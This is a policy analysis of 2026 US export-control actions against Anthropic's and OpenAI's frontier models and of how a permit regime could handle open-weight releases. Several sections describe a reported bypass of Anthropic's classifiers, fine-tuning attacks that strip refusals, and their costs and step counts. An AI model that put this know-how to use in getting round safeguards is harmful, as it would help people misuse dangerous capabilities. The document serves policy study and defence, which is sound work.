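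Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The letter required the company, until further notice, to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or making it available to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

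The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, since an internet address may show where a customer is but not their nationality. The company therefore disabled both models that evening for every customer, including Americans, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

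Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. The department regularly sends such letters to stop chip makers from supplying particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never sent one this broad. One of the letter's two legal grounds was a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how that rule justifies requiring a licence for an accountant in Canada. The other was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That power fits the models better, but it does not settle whether access to them is an export.

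### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's staff met officials on June 15 and then negotiated with them almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed unavailable.

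Four days later, a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable on July 1. It did not give Mythos to everyone who had been due to receive it, and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other domestic and foreign partners. The government therefore continued to influence who could use Mythos after the legal requirement had ended.

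The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on June 26 by releasing a preview to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

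In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI had concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" cyber level in the company's safety policy. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The government evidently wanted more caution than OpenAI's policy required, but it did not publish its own threshold.

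The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Public | Anthropic's chosen partners | Not released |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers | Not released |
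| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Organisations on the government's list | About 20 approved companies at first |
| From July 1 | Public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion | Limited preview until clearance on July 8 |

The licence requirement lasted 18 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in its preview. Both periods were shorter than the 60 days that the 2024 model act would give its judges for a first decision. But only a few models were involved, and senior officials gave them personal attention. An agency with dozens of applications could not rely on daily talks between a cabinet department and each developer.

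### What Anthropic had to show

Anthropic had no published standard for what would satisfy the government. The best account of how it got its models back is its own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but the company had an interest in showing that the danger was small.

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable do. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they could not get from other models, so shutting down Fable would have done little to prevent that misuse. The results do not rule out a more serious bypass that nobody had yet found.

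Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would still have an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch someone who keeps trying. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently achieve complete resistance, so an official who demanded it would never approve a model.

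The new classifier adds protection but blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it does, Anthropic passes the request to an older model and tells the user. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a slightly successful bypass would reach only low-risk material. It had also begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempted bypasses, which it acknowledged hurt its relations with customers.

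The company also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, assign staff to joint research and provide computing power for official tests. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments. These commitments resemble permit conditions, but they came out of a private negotiation, so other developers cannot tell which ones the government would consider essential.

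A public standard for judging bypasses would help, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on four questions:

1. How far does it take the attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
2. How many kinds of attack does it make possible?
3. How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
4. How easily could someone else find or obtain it?

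By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two questions. It might score fairly high on the third, since the company describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A regulator would have to decide how to weigh the answers. The first question should count most, because a simple and well-known technique poses little danger if it only reveals what older models already provide.

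### Private letters and the lack of an appeal

Lutnick's first letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. The government published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register, its official journal of rules and notices, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Some secrecy is reasonable when details would show attackers how to repeat the technique. But Anthropic says that officials at first gave even the company only a verbal account of a possible bypass, with no written evidence.

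In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, not because of a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He credited the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce. S&P Global (2026) reports his testimony but does not say whether CAISI had evaluated Fable before the letter went out. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already thought so on June 12, its analysis would not easily explain why Commerce acted so urgently.

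Kessler also confirmed that Commerce did not need any other department's approval to send the is-informed letter. It could therefore impose the licence requirement alone in an afternoon, although the State, Defense and Energy departments would normally also have reviewed an application from Anthropic for a licence.

Congress largely exempted export decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and argued, among other things, that export law does not cover access to a hosted model. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, so it may never have to argue in court that the law does cover such access.

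Anthropic got its models back through negotiation, and it was well placed to negotiate because it had a valuation above $900 billion, technical staff to send to Washington and months of contact with the officials involved. A start-up that suddenly lost its only product might run out of money before it got a meeting. The FRONTIER Act would help such a company more than the current system does, because emergency orders under the Act would come with a hearing and a time limit, whereas the June letter applied "until further notice".

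Customers had even less say, and some lost a tool they were using to defend their own systems. Axios reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber defences of American allies. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that such sudden cut-offs would hurt the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. There is no public estimate of the total cost. The events show that a permit tied to users' nationality would need a long notice period, because developers can't collect and check identity documents from millions of people in an evening.

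### The August framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by August 1, the deadline in the June order, and briefed leading AI companies on August 4, but it had not published the text by September 10. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies outside the briefing could have trouble deciding whether to opt in. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review or whether one took place. Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process productive.

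Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has argued against anything more formal, saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government finished writing it. His objection is reasonable for technical tests, which go out of date quickly as models improve. But Congress could write into law a duty to give reasons, a deadline for decisions and a right to a hearing, none of which depends on what the latest model can do, and leave the tests to officials.

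### Whether this is licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, because the government has decided what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. It also thinks the secrecy invites abuse, since an administration could give its own party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's release while allowing a competitor's.

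The administration says that the framework is voluntary, which the June order supports, and that Commerce used existing law to deal with a particular risk. But when a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler's answer sounded much like a warning. He said BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers stay outside the order's process, and the industry is now aware of this, S&P Global reports. A company that expects a licence requirement if it declines a review is not free to decline in practice.

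The label fits some of these events better than others. Anthropic legally needed a licence in June. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6, but it received its request less than two weeks after Commerce had cut off Anthropic, which, by the official's account, had resisted a request to pause. OpenAI's consent is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done without that example. The August framework is harder to classify. It is a review if officials can only test a model and give advice, but it works as a permit if a company has reason to think it must wait for their approval. Even the unpublished text might not settle this, because much depends on what officials tell companies in private.

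It is also unclear whether politics influenced the June letter. The Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, when it designated the company a supply chain risk, and Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled the company out. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If the government had published its reasons, it would have been easier to tell whether the decision was about security or retaliation.

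The two sides disagree more about how the government should restrict a model than about whether it should have that power, and the critics have the better case on procedure. The think tank wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

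### Open-weight models and the framework

The August framework apparently does not cover open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites people familiar with the matter, who said officials told American companies at the August 4 meeting that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption also applies to US companies' models, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also describes an exemption for open models. Without the framework's text, nobody outside the process can check how it defines an open model or whether the exemption has limits.

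The June order defines covered models by their cyber abilities and does not distinguish between open and closed ones, so the exemption does not come from the order. Cairncross has said the administration wants to support American open-source AI. Officials may also have reasoned that open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so the government will already have seen a dangerous ability in a closed model by the time an open one has it.

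That reasoning leaves out the safeguards. The government let Fable return with a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, but people who download a model's weights can run it without one. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. If officials can review only some models before release, the most capable open ones should be among the first, because a government letter can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

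Under the exemption, American open-weight developers can publish without a review, but they have no established way to find out whether the government would object. A developer of a very capable model might prefer a voluntary review to the risk of receiving an is-informed letter just before publication.

### Where export controls can still act after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning stages that many people have to pass through and only a few companies control. The published file is not a chokepoint, because anyone who has it can pass it on, and the export rules exclude it anyway.

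Chips are the clearest candidate for export controls. They are physical goods, so nobody disputes that shipping them abroad is an export, and a foreign company needs large numbers of them to train a frontier model or serve one to many customers. Companies can evade the controls, however. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. Chip controls also do little to restrict small models. The compressed example model fits on one high-end consumer graphics card, and a country that cannot import thousands of data-centre chips can still obtain many such cards.

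The government might also regulate American cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers abroad, since it can identify the provider even though the weights are public. But restricting that service would raise the same question as the Fable letter, whether remote access is an export. BIS would have a stronger legal basis if Congress passed the remote access bill. The customer could also take the same weights to a foreign provider.

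Officials could also control private models that developers build from published weights. The 2025 rule did this for closed models that had received a great deal of further training. Such a control would keep a valuable new model from going abroad while leaving the original publicly available.

The government cannot reverse a release, so its last chance to control the weights themselves is before publication, while they are still a private file that export law plausibly covers. Commerce could send the developer a letter requiring a licence to release them to foreign persons. The developer would answer that posting the weights openly counts as publishing them, which puts them outside the rules. This would be a good argument, because export regulators do not generally require permission to publish civilian technology, and the government would be relying on an untested theory to stop the release.

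China may soon apply a licence at this stage. Its government's draft rules, open for comment until November 15, 2026, would restrict exports of some advanced models, using thresholds that include 10^26 FLOP of training and two trillion parameters. Shivam explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the restrictions would not cover access through websites and programming interfaces. The draft would thus control the transfer of the technology, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted a service whose weights had never left Anthropic's control. If the final rules treat posting weights online as an export, a Chinese laboratory could keep offering its chatbot worldwide but would need a licence before letting foreigners download the model behind it.

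## Whether an open-weight release can meet the conditions of a permit

Suppose the example company has trained its model, which is high-concern because of its benchmark scores, and has permits to train it and hold its weights. It now applies under the 2024 model act for permission to post the weights on a public website. The agency would score the same seven factors as for a hosted chatbot, but the company would lose control of the model once it published the weights.

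### The seven factors applied to a public file

The agency would first ask for evidence that the model is robustly aligned under plausible conditions. The company can test the weights it plans to publish as thoroughly as any hosted model. But those conditions include fine-tuning by other people, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a developer has to consider the full range of possible variants. Good behaviour in the original model is little evidence of how a copy will behave after somebody has trained it to obey every request.

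The company could do very little about traceability. It could make downloaders register, but it would not know who received copies from them, and it would never see the questions people ask on their own machines. Watermarks would not help much, because the software that generates the text usually adds them, and whoever runs the model chooses the software.

A plan to keep the model out of countries without adequate AI laws would consist mostly of licence terms. *Beyond the Binary* illustrates the weakness of such terms with Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited it.

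The company also could not forbid later changes that make the model more dangerous. At best it could make such changes difficult, and how difficult is a technical question.

The company could do part of what the agency wants on monitoring and shutdown. It could watch public sites for dangerous derivatives, collect reports from researchers and warn users, but it could not see private use or switch off anyone's copy. The AI Alliance's *RAISE Act Campaign* objects on similar grounds to New York's bill, which it says would require developers to monitor downstream use and report unauthorised use of released weights within 72 hours. It calls this infeasible for open source. The objection is right if developers must discover every misuse, but they can feasibly report the misuse they learn about. *SB 53 FAQs* explains that California's transparency and incident-reporting rules apply to large developers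 whether or not they publish their weights.

The last two factors are the model's direct dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking, and its ability to advance AI research or survive on its own. A publisher is in nearly the same position as a host here, because both can test for these abilities before release, though the publisher's tests must include fine-tuned versions. The publisher can also release a safety policy and a model card, which describes the model and its test results. The EU's code of practice relies on this kind of work. *Beyond the Binary* reports that the code acknowledges developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, and so encourages them to focus on earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

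One response is that the act puts these duties on the wrong party. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) criticises S.B. 1047 for using "release" and "deploy" without defining them. It proposes defining release as making weights and code available, and deployment as running a system that uses them. Under those definitions, most of the seven factors describe things only a model's operator can do. A hospital with its own copy of a model can monitor it, trace its use and shut it down. An agency could therefore judge the publisher on what the model can do, and each large operator on how it runs its service.

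This division works well for hospitals and cloud companies, but not for someone who plans an attack at home and never applies for a permit. The decision to publish therefore has to account for users whom nobody supervises.

### Whether the 2024 act bans open-weight release

Thezvi argues that if officials take the draft's factors seriously, a high-concern model with open weights must be illegal. He counts eight factors, after combining two dangers that the draft originally listed separately, and thinks an open-weight model would score zero on five of them: alignment, traceability, limits on where people use it, control of modifications, and monitoring with shutdown. In his view, the company could perhaps share its source code or training data, but not the weights. He thinks any reasonable set of criteria for models this dangerous would have the same result.

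The act contains no such ban. Its clause on open-source frontier systems requires officials to weigh the risk of an irreversible release fairly against the benefits of open development, and it rules out automatic decisions. Green-Lowe, the head of the Center for AI Policy, defended the draft in his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, arguing that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly so as not to disadvantage open approaches. He also denied a critic's claim that the act would force all open-source projects to track their users. He is right, since most would never need a permit, but a high-concern project would lose points if it had no way to trace its users.

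Whether the factors and the clause are consistent depends partly on the passing score, which the draft does not specify. The agency would score the eight deployment factors and the four general ones that apply to every permit, such as insurance. If all twelve counted equally and the company got full marks wherever an open-weight developer could, it would score 7 out of 12, or 58 percent. The agency could approve the release if the passing score were 50 percent. The clause would not stop officials from choosing 60 percent instead, and the agency would then refuse every open-weight model that needed a permit, even without a rule that mentions open source.

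The definition of high concern matters even more. Thezvi does not see how a model could be high-concern and still be safe to publish. He is right about models with a proven dangerous ability, because they could not plausibly get full marks on the danger factors. For such a model, the clause would give the company little more than a hearing. But the act also treats a model as high-concern if it is at or very near the frontier, because such models pose "important threats that are not yet fully understood". Tests can reduce that uncertainty. If determined attackers fine-tune the model and still can't get it to do anything dangerous, the lack of an off switch matters much less, and officials could weigh the benefits and approve the release in good faith.

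The two parts therefore conflict unless a model turns out to be less dangerous than officials feared. The drafters could remove most of the conflict by counting missing controls only against models that have a dangerous ability.

The company could still be sued over an approved release. Under the act's strict liability rules, a developer could not defend itself on the grounds that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment. The company would need insurance against what strangers do with copies it can't recall, for as long as those copies exist. An insurer might refuse to offer that policy at a price the company could pay, and the company would then lose points on the insurance factor too.

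### What happened when OpenAI attacked its own model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo safeguards, even those designed to resist tampering, with at most several hundred steps of further training, each of which adjusts the weights once. Officials should therefore assume that refusals will disappear and ask what the model can do without them.

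Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of the model's two versions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They first made a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as the original. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, teaching it to use a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions.

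They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", its threshold for significantly increasing the risk of severe harm. For biology, they also compared them with those of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
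| Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Experiments that have gone wrong | Worse | Clearly better |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |

The fine-tuned model beat human experts on the long answers but did worse than them at finding errors in protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

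Training the models for hacking made little difference. None of them completed a task on simulated computer networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. That many attempts would probably reveal an attacker on a live system. But someone searching public code for flaws could make them without being noticed, and nobody can limit how often people run a downloaded model.

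OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release: whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The company's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

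The test attack on gpt-oss is a good template for a permit application, but an agency should not accept the results as they stand. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. They also used fairly small training sets and simple software tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI ran most of the tests itself and wanted to release the model, so an agency should have an outside team repeat the attack.

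The findings are also dated. In August 2025, every model the researchers evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity. Eight months later, Anthropic was limiting access to Mythos because it was so good at finding software flaws. Officials would have to repeat the tests for every new generation of models.

Few applicants could supply this evidence today. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. The tests could also be expensive. If an agency required an attack budget of $1 million, the low end of what OpenAI assumed, the tests would add about 12 percent to the example model's training cost.

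### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Attackers can easily remove a model's refusals because the underlying knowledge is still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to keep models from learning that knowledge during training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents that might relate to biological threats.

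With the stricter filter, the researchers removed every document that contained enough terms from a keyword list, which came to about 8 percent of the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put many of them back. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

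The researchers then attacked the models with 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about threat-related biology. The filtered models withstood this training, making them more than ten times as durable as models with earlier safeguards. Harmless training did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. This matters for honest users because a firm that adapts a model for its help desk should not disable its safeguards by accident.

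However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $68 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble obtaining good training data. Other researchers spent over $200,000 making the relatively harmless dataset used in the attack, along with related datasets and tests, a cost that would deter most amateurs but not a state.

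Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. An attacker who has the right papers may therefore still get help understanding them.

Nobody has shown publicly that the method works as well on a frontier model. The example model would use over 260 times as much training computation as the models in the study, and it might be able to work out missing facts from general biology. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This doesn't contradict the study, because halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it. But an agency should ask for evidence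 of what a filter achieved, since a developer's statement that it used one proves little.

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering training data to work best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Hacking is probably a harder case because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. A developer that filtered out the data that teaches this skill would end up with a poor coding assistant.

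A laboratory also has to decide on filtering before it starts training. If the example company plans ahead, a filter that takes 1 percent of the computation will cost about $80,000. If officials object only when the company applies to publish, it will have to spend another $8 million to train a new model. When an open-weight laboratory applies for a training permit, officials should therefore ask which subjects it will leave out of the training data.

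Newer work has made the evidence easier to compare but has not made safeguards reliable. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of attack. It found that earlier studies differed in their attacks, assumptions and measures, so officials could not tell whether one applicant's model was harder to tamper with than another's. A standard set of attacks would solve that problem if the agency kept adding new ones.

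*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes an outsider can make to a model. It treats worst-case fine-tuning tests as a necessary step before release and says auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal workings. For now, then, an agency should credit a publisher for the absence of an ability only if the model still lacks it after such fine-tuning, and should give no credit for refusals.

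### Marginal risk

An agency that finds a dangerous ability still has to decide whether publishing the model would add much risk. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Suppose ten people a year could carry out a certain attack with what is already available, and eleven could once the example model is public. The model's marginal risk is one additional attacker a year, even though all eleven might use it.

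This is a sensible test because refusing a permit can prevent only the harm that the release would add. But the result depends on which models the release is compared with. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and, in biology, with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, which represented the most that an attacker might get out of a closed model by tricking it. Including closed models makes a new release look less harmful. That may be misleading, since a company that hosts a model can notice an attacker and close the account.

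Models with similar test scores can also differ in who can use them. If the best existing open-weight model needs a rack of expensive chips and the example model runs on a single graphics card, publishing the example model gives the same ability to many more people. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use might matter in this way, although they based their estimate on scores alone.

The test's greatest weakness appears when an agency applies it repeatedly. Suppose open-weight models score up to 40 on a 100-point scale of danger, and the agency approves any model that exceeds the highest existing score by no more than three points. After ten approvals the highest score could be 70, even though no single decision looked serious. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and want developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that small increases don't add up to a high or critical level.

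An agency could set a maximum score, say 60, and refuse any model above it unless the model only matches one whose weights are already public. Refusing such a model would prevent almost nothing, and allowing it would not raise the baseline for judging the next one. But this rule needs precise tests. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several points wide, so officials could easily mistake a three-point increase for a match.

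In 2024, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models instead of restricting them immediately. Officials would collect and evaluate evidence and respond to specific risks. They could still restrict certain future classes of weights if the risks of making them widely available sufficiently outweighed the benefits.

That choice was easier to defend when open models were further behind. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate that they trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By February 2026, *TamperBench* put the gap at only several months and noted that leading closed-model developers had warned that their models might be crossing critical thresholds. If both are right, officials have only months between the first warning about a closed model and the release of an open model with similar abilities.

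NTIA's approach depends on having evidence early enough to act on it. But the August framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, so officials may not see one until it is released to the public.

### Approval by capability and tiered release

Several permit designs would allow some open-weight releases but not all. In the simplest, the agency sets a limit on each dangerous ability and approves every model that stays below all the limits. Some companies have adopted internal versions of this idea. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) sets out a framework for weighing risks when deciding whether to release a model. But according to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta then published its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against the framework. A permit would at least require developers to show their results to the agency.

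The agency would have to measure what the model can do after a determined attack, and leave room for what people will learn to do later:

worst-case score + margin for later improvement < limit

If the limit is 60 and the example model scores 48 after the attack, it passes with a margin of 10 and fails with a margin of 15. Officials could base the margin on how much outsiders improved earlier open-weight models in the year after release, but there is little research to guide them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that this untapped ability is not well understood, although fairly small amounts of extra training can significantly raise a model's performance. If the margin is too small, the agency will approve a model that becomes dangerous after its weights have been released and can't be recalled.

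*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release, which gives officials more choices than yes or no. A harmless model could go to everyone, a more dangerous one to vetted laboratories, and the most dangerous could stay on its developer's computers. For each tier, the agency would have to measure both the model's abilities and how well the recipients protect their copies. Researchers could still use a model that is slightly too dangerous for the public, so officials would feel less pressure to approve everything. The likely mistake is to treat the middle tier as safer than it is, when one leak from a vetted laboratory would make the model public.

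### Staged access and delayed release

Under staged access, officials would have to measure what goes wrong as each larger group gets the model. If little goes wrong because a group had few opportunities to cause harm, officials may wrongly conclude that the model poses little risk.

Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to use the model for a serious attack. If the company first gives the weights to 1,000 people, the chance that the group includes such a user is only about 1 percent. Six months without an attack attempt would therefore be almost no evidence that a wider release is safe, and vetting would make the group even less typical of later users. A hosted service with a million users would include about ten such people, and the company could look for them in its records. The hosted service is therefore a better first stage than a limited release of the weights. It would not show what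 people can do by fine-tuning the model, so the agency would also need worst-case tests.

Another option is to make open-weight developers wait until closed models have had the same ability for a fixed period. If the period is six months and a closed model with comparable abilities went on sale in September, the example company could publish in March. Defenders would have those six months to prepare.

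The agency would have to measure when a closed model first had each dangerous ability, whether the open-weight model matches it, and how much defenders have done in the meantime. Officials would be most tempted to skip the last measurement. If hospitals and water companies have installed few of the available fixes after six months, the delay has achieved little. The delay should also be longer for biological abilities than for hacking.

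The rule adds little delay for laboratories that are already several months behind, because much of the waiting period will have passed by the time they finish training. But an open-weight laboratory that reaches an ability first might never be allowed to publish, because there would be no closed model to start the waiting period. To prevent this, officials would need to let the laboratory's own hosted service start it instead.

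Little recorded misuse of the closed model would also be weak evidence that an open-weight release would be safe, because the closed model's safeguards may have prevented misuse and the open-weight version won't have them.

Every design that involves waiting needs a deadline. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a maximum length for federal reviews, with release as the default when time runs out. After that, the government could hold a model back only by invoking a defined legal power and explaining why. This is a good rule for hosted models, since officials who miss something can still act later. For open weights, an expired deadline could lead to the irreversible release of a model that nobody had properly examined. The agency should have to finish the worst-case tests within a fixed time, and if it doesn't, a court should decide quickly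 whether to grant a short extension.

### Publishing a smaller version

If an agency refuses to let a developer publish a model, the developer could still publish a weaker one made from it. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier laboratories to distil their models into small "analog" versions and release those openly. Outside researchers could study how the small model works and test ways to make it safer, and the laboratory could apply their findings to the large one. The paper cites evidence that safety methods developed on modest-sized models can also work on much larger ones.

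If a small model distilled from the example model were released instead, a permit agency could refuse the full model and still preserve some of the research that open weights make possible. Officials would have to test the small model separately, because distillation can pass on dangerous knowledge along with useful skills. They would also have to check periodically whether findings from small models hold for large ones. If the findings don't hold, researchers could spend years making the public version safe without learning much about the model that worried the agency. A start-up that wanted to build a product on the full model would gain very little, because the small version would lack many of the abilities it needed.

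## Effects on open-weight developers, their users and foreign competition

When an agency refuses to let a developer publish a model's weights, everyone who would have built on them has to find a substitute. In 2026 the closest one was usually Chinese. The burden of a permit requirement therefore depends heavily on how soon a comparable model appears elsewhere and whether that model is subject to American law.

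### What each group would pay

The 2024 model act names no fee amounts, so most of its costs would come from waiting, legal exposure and lost access. For a high-concern model, they would fall roughly like this:

| Group | Direct cost | Delay | Legal risk | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Security staff and tests; no fee for open-source systems | Up to 60 days per decision | Strict liability for what others do with the model | The release itself |
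| Fine-tuner | Probably small | Up to 60 days, even for a weekend's work | Misdemeanour for improving a frontier model without a permit | The base model |
| Hosting firm | Fees and inspections | Up to 60 days to hold each model, and again to deploy it | Penalties for breaking permit conditions | A product that it can sell without the developer's help |
| Business with its own copy | Fees and security | Up to 60 days before it can switch models | Misdemeanour for using a frontier model without a permit | Low prices and control of its data |
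| Researcher | No fee | Up to 60 days for each set of weights | Same as for a business | Access to the model's internal workings |

Waiting for a permit hurts an open-weight developer because its lead is short. If rivals will match a model in five months, one 60-day decision uses up 40 percent of that lead. The developer would also have to pay for security and testing. The 60-person start-up in the earlier example needed a security team at $7.2 million a year. Even if it could disband the team when it published after six months, it would spend $3.6 million on security and at least $1 million on testing its model by attacking it, which together is more than half of what it spent on training.

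A hosting firm that offers ten high-concern models needs 20 permits if it must get separate permission to hold and to deploy each one. Customers who want a new model will go to whichever rival gets its permit first.

A business that loses its private copy of a model has to buy access at a provider's price. According to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*, DeepSeek lists its V4 Flash model at $0.28 per million output tokens and Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $25. A company that generates 10 billion output tokens a month would pay $2,800 for V4 Flash and $250,000 for Opus. Few companies would face the full increase, because Opus is a much stronger model and cheaper closed models exist. Switching also takes work, and a joint report of November 20, 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warns that replacing models already embedded in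 other products can take months.

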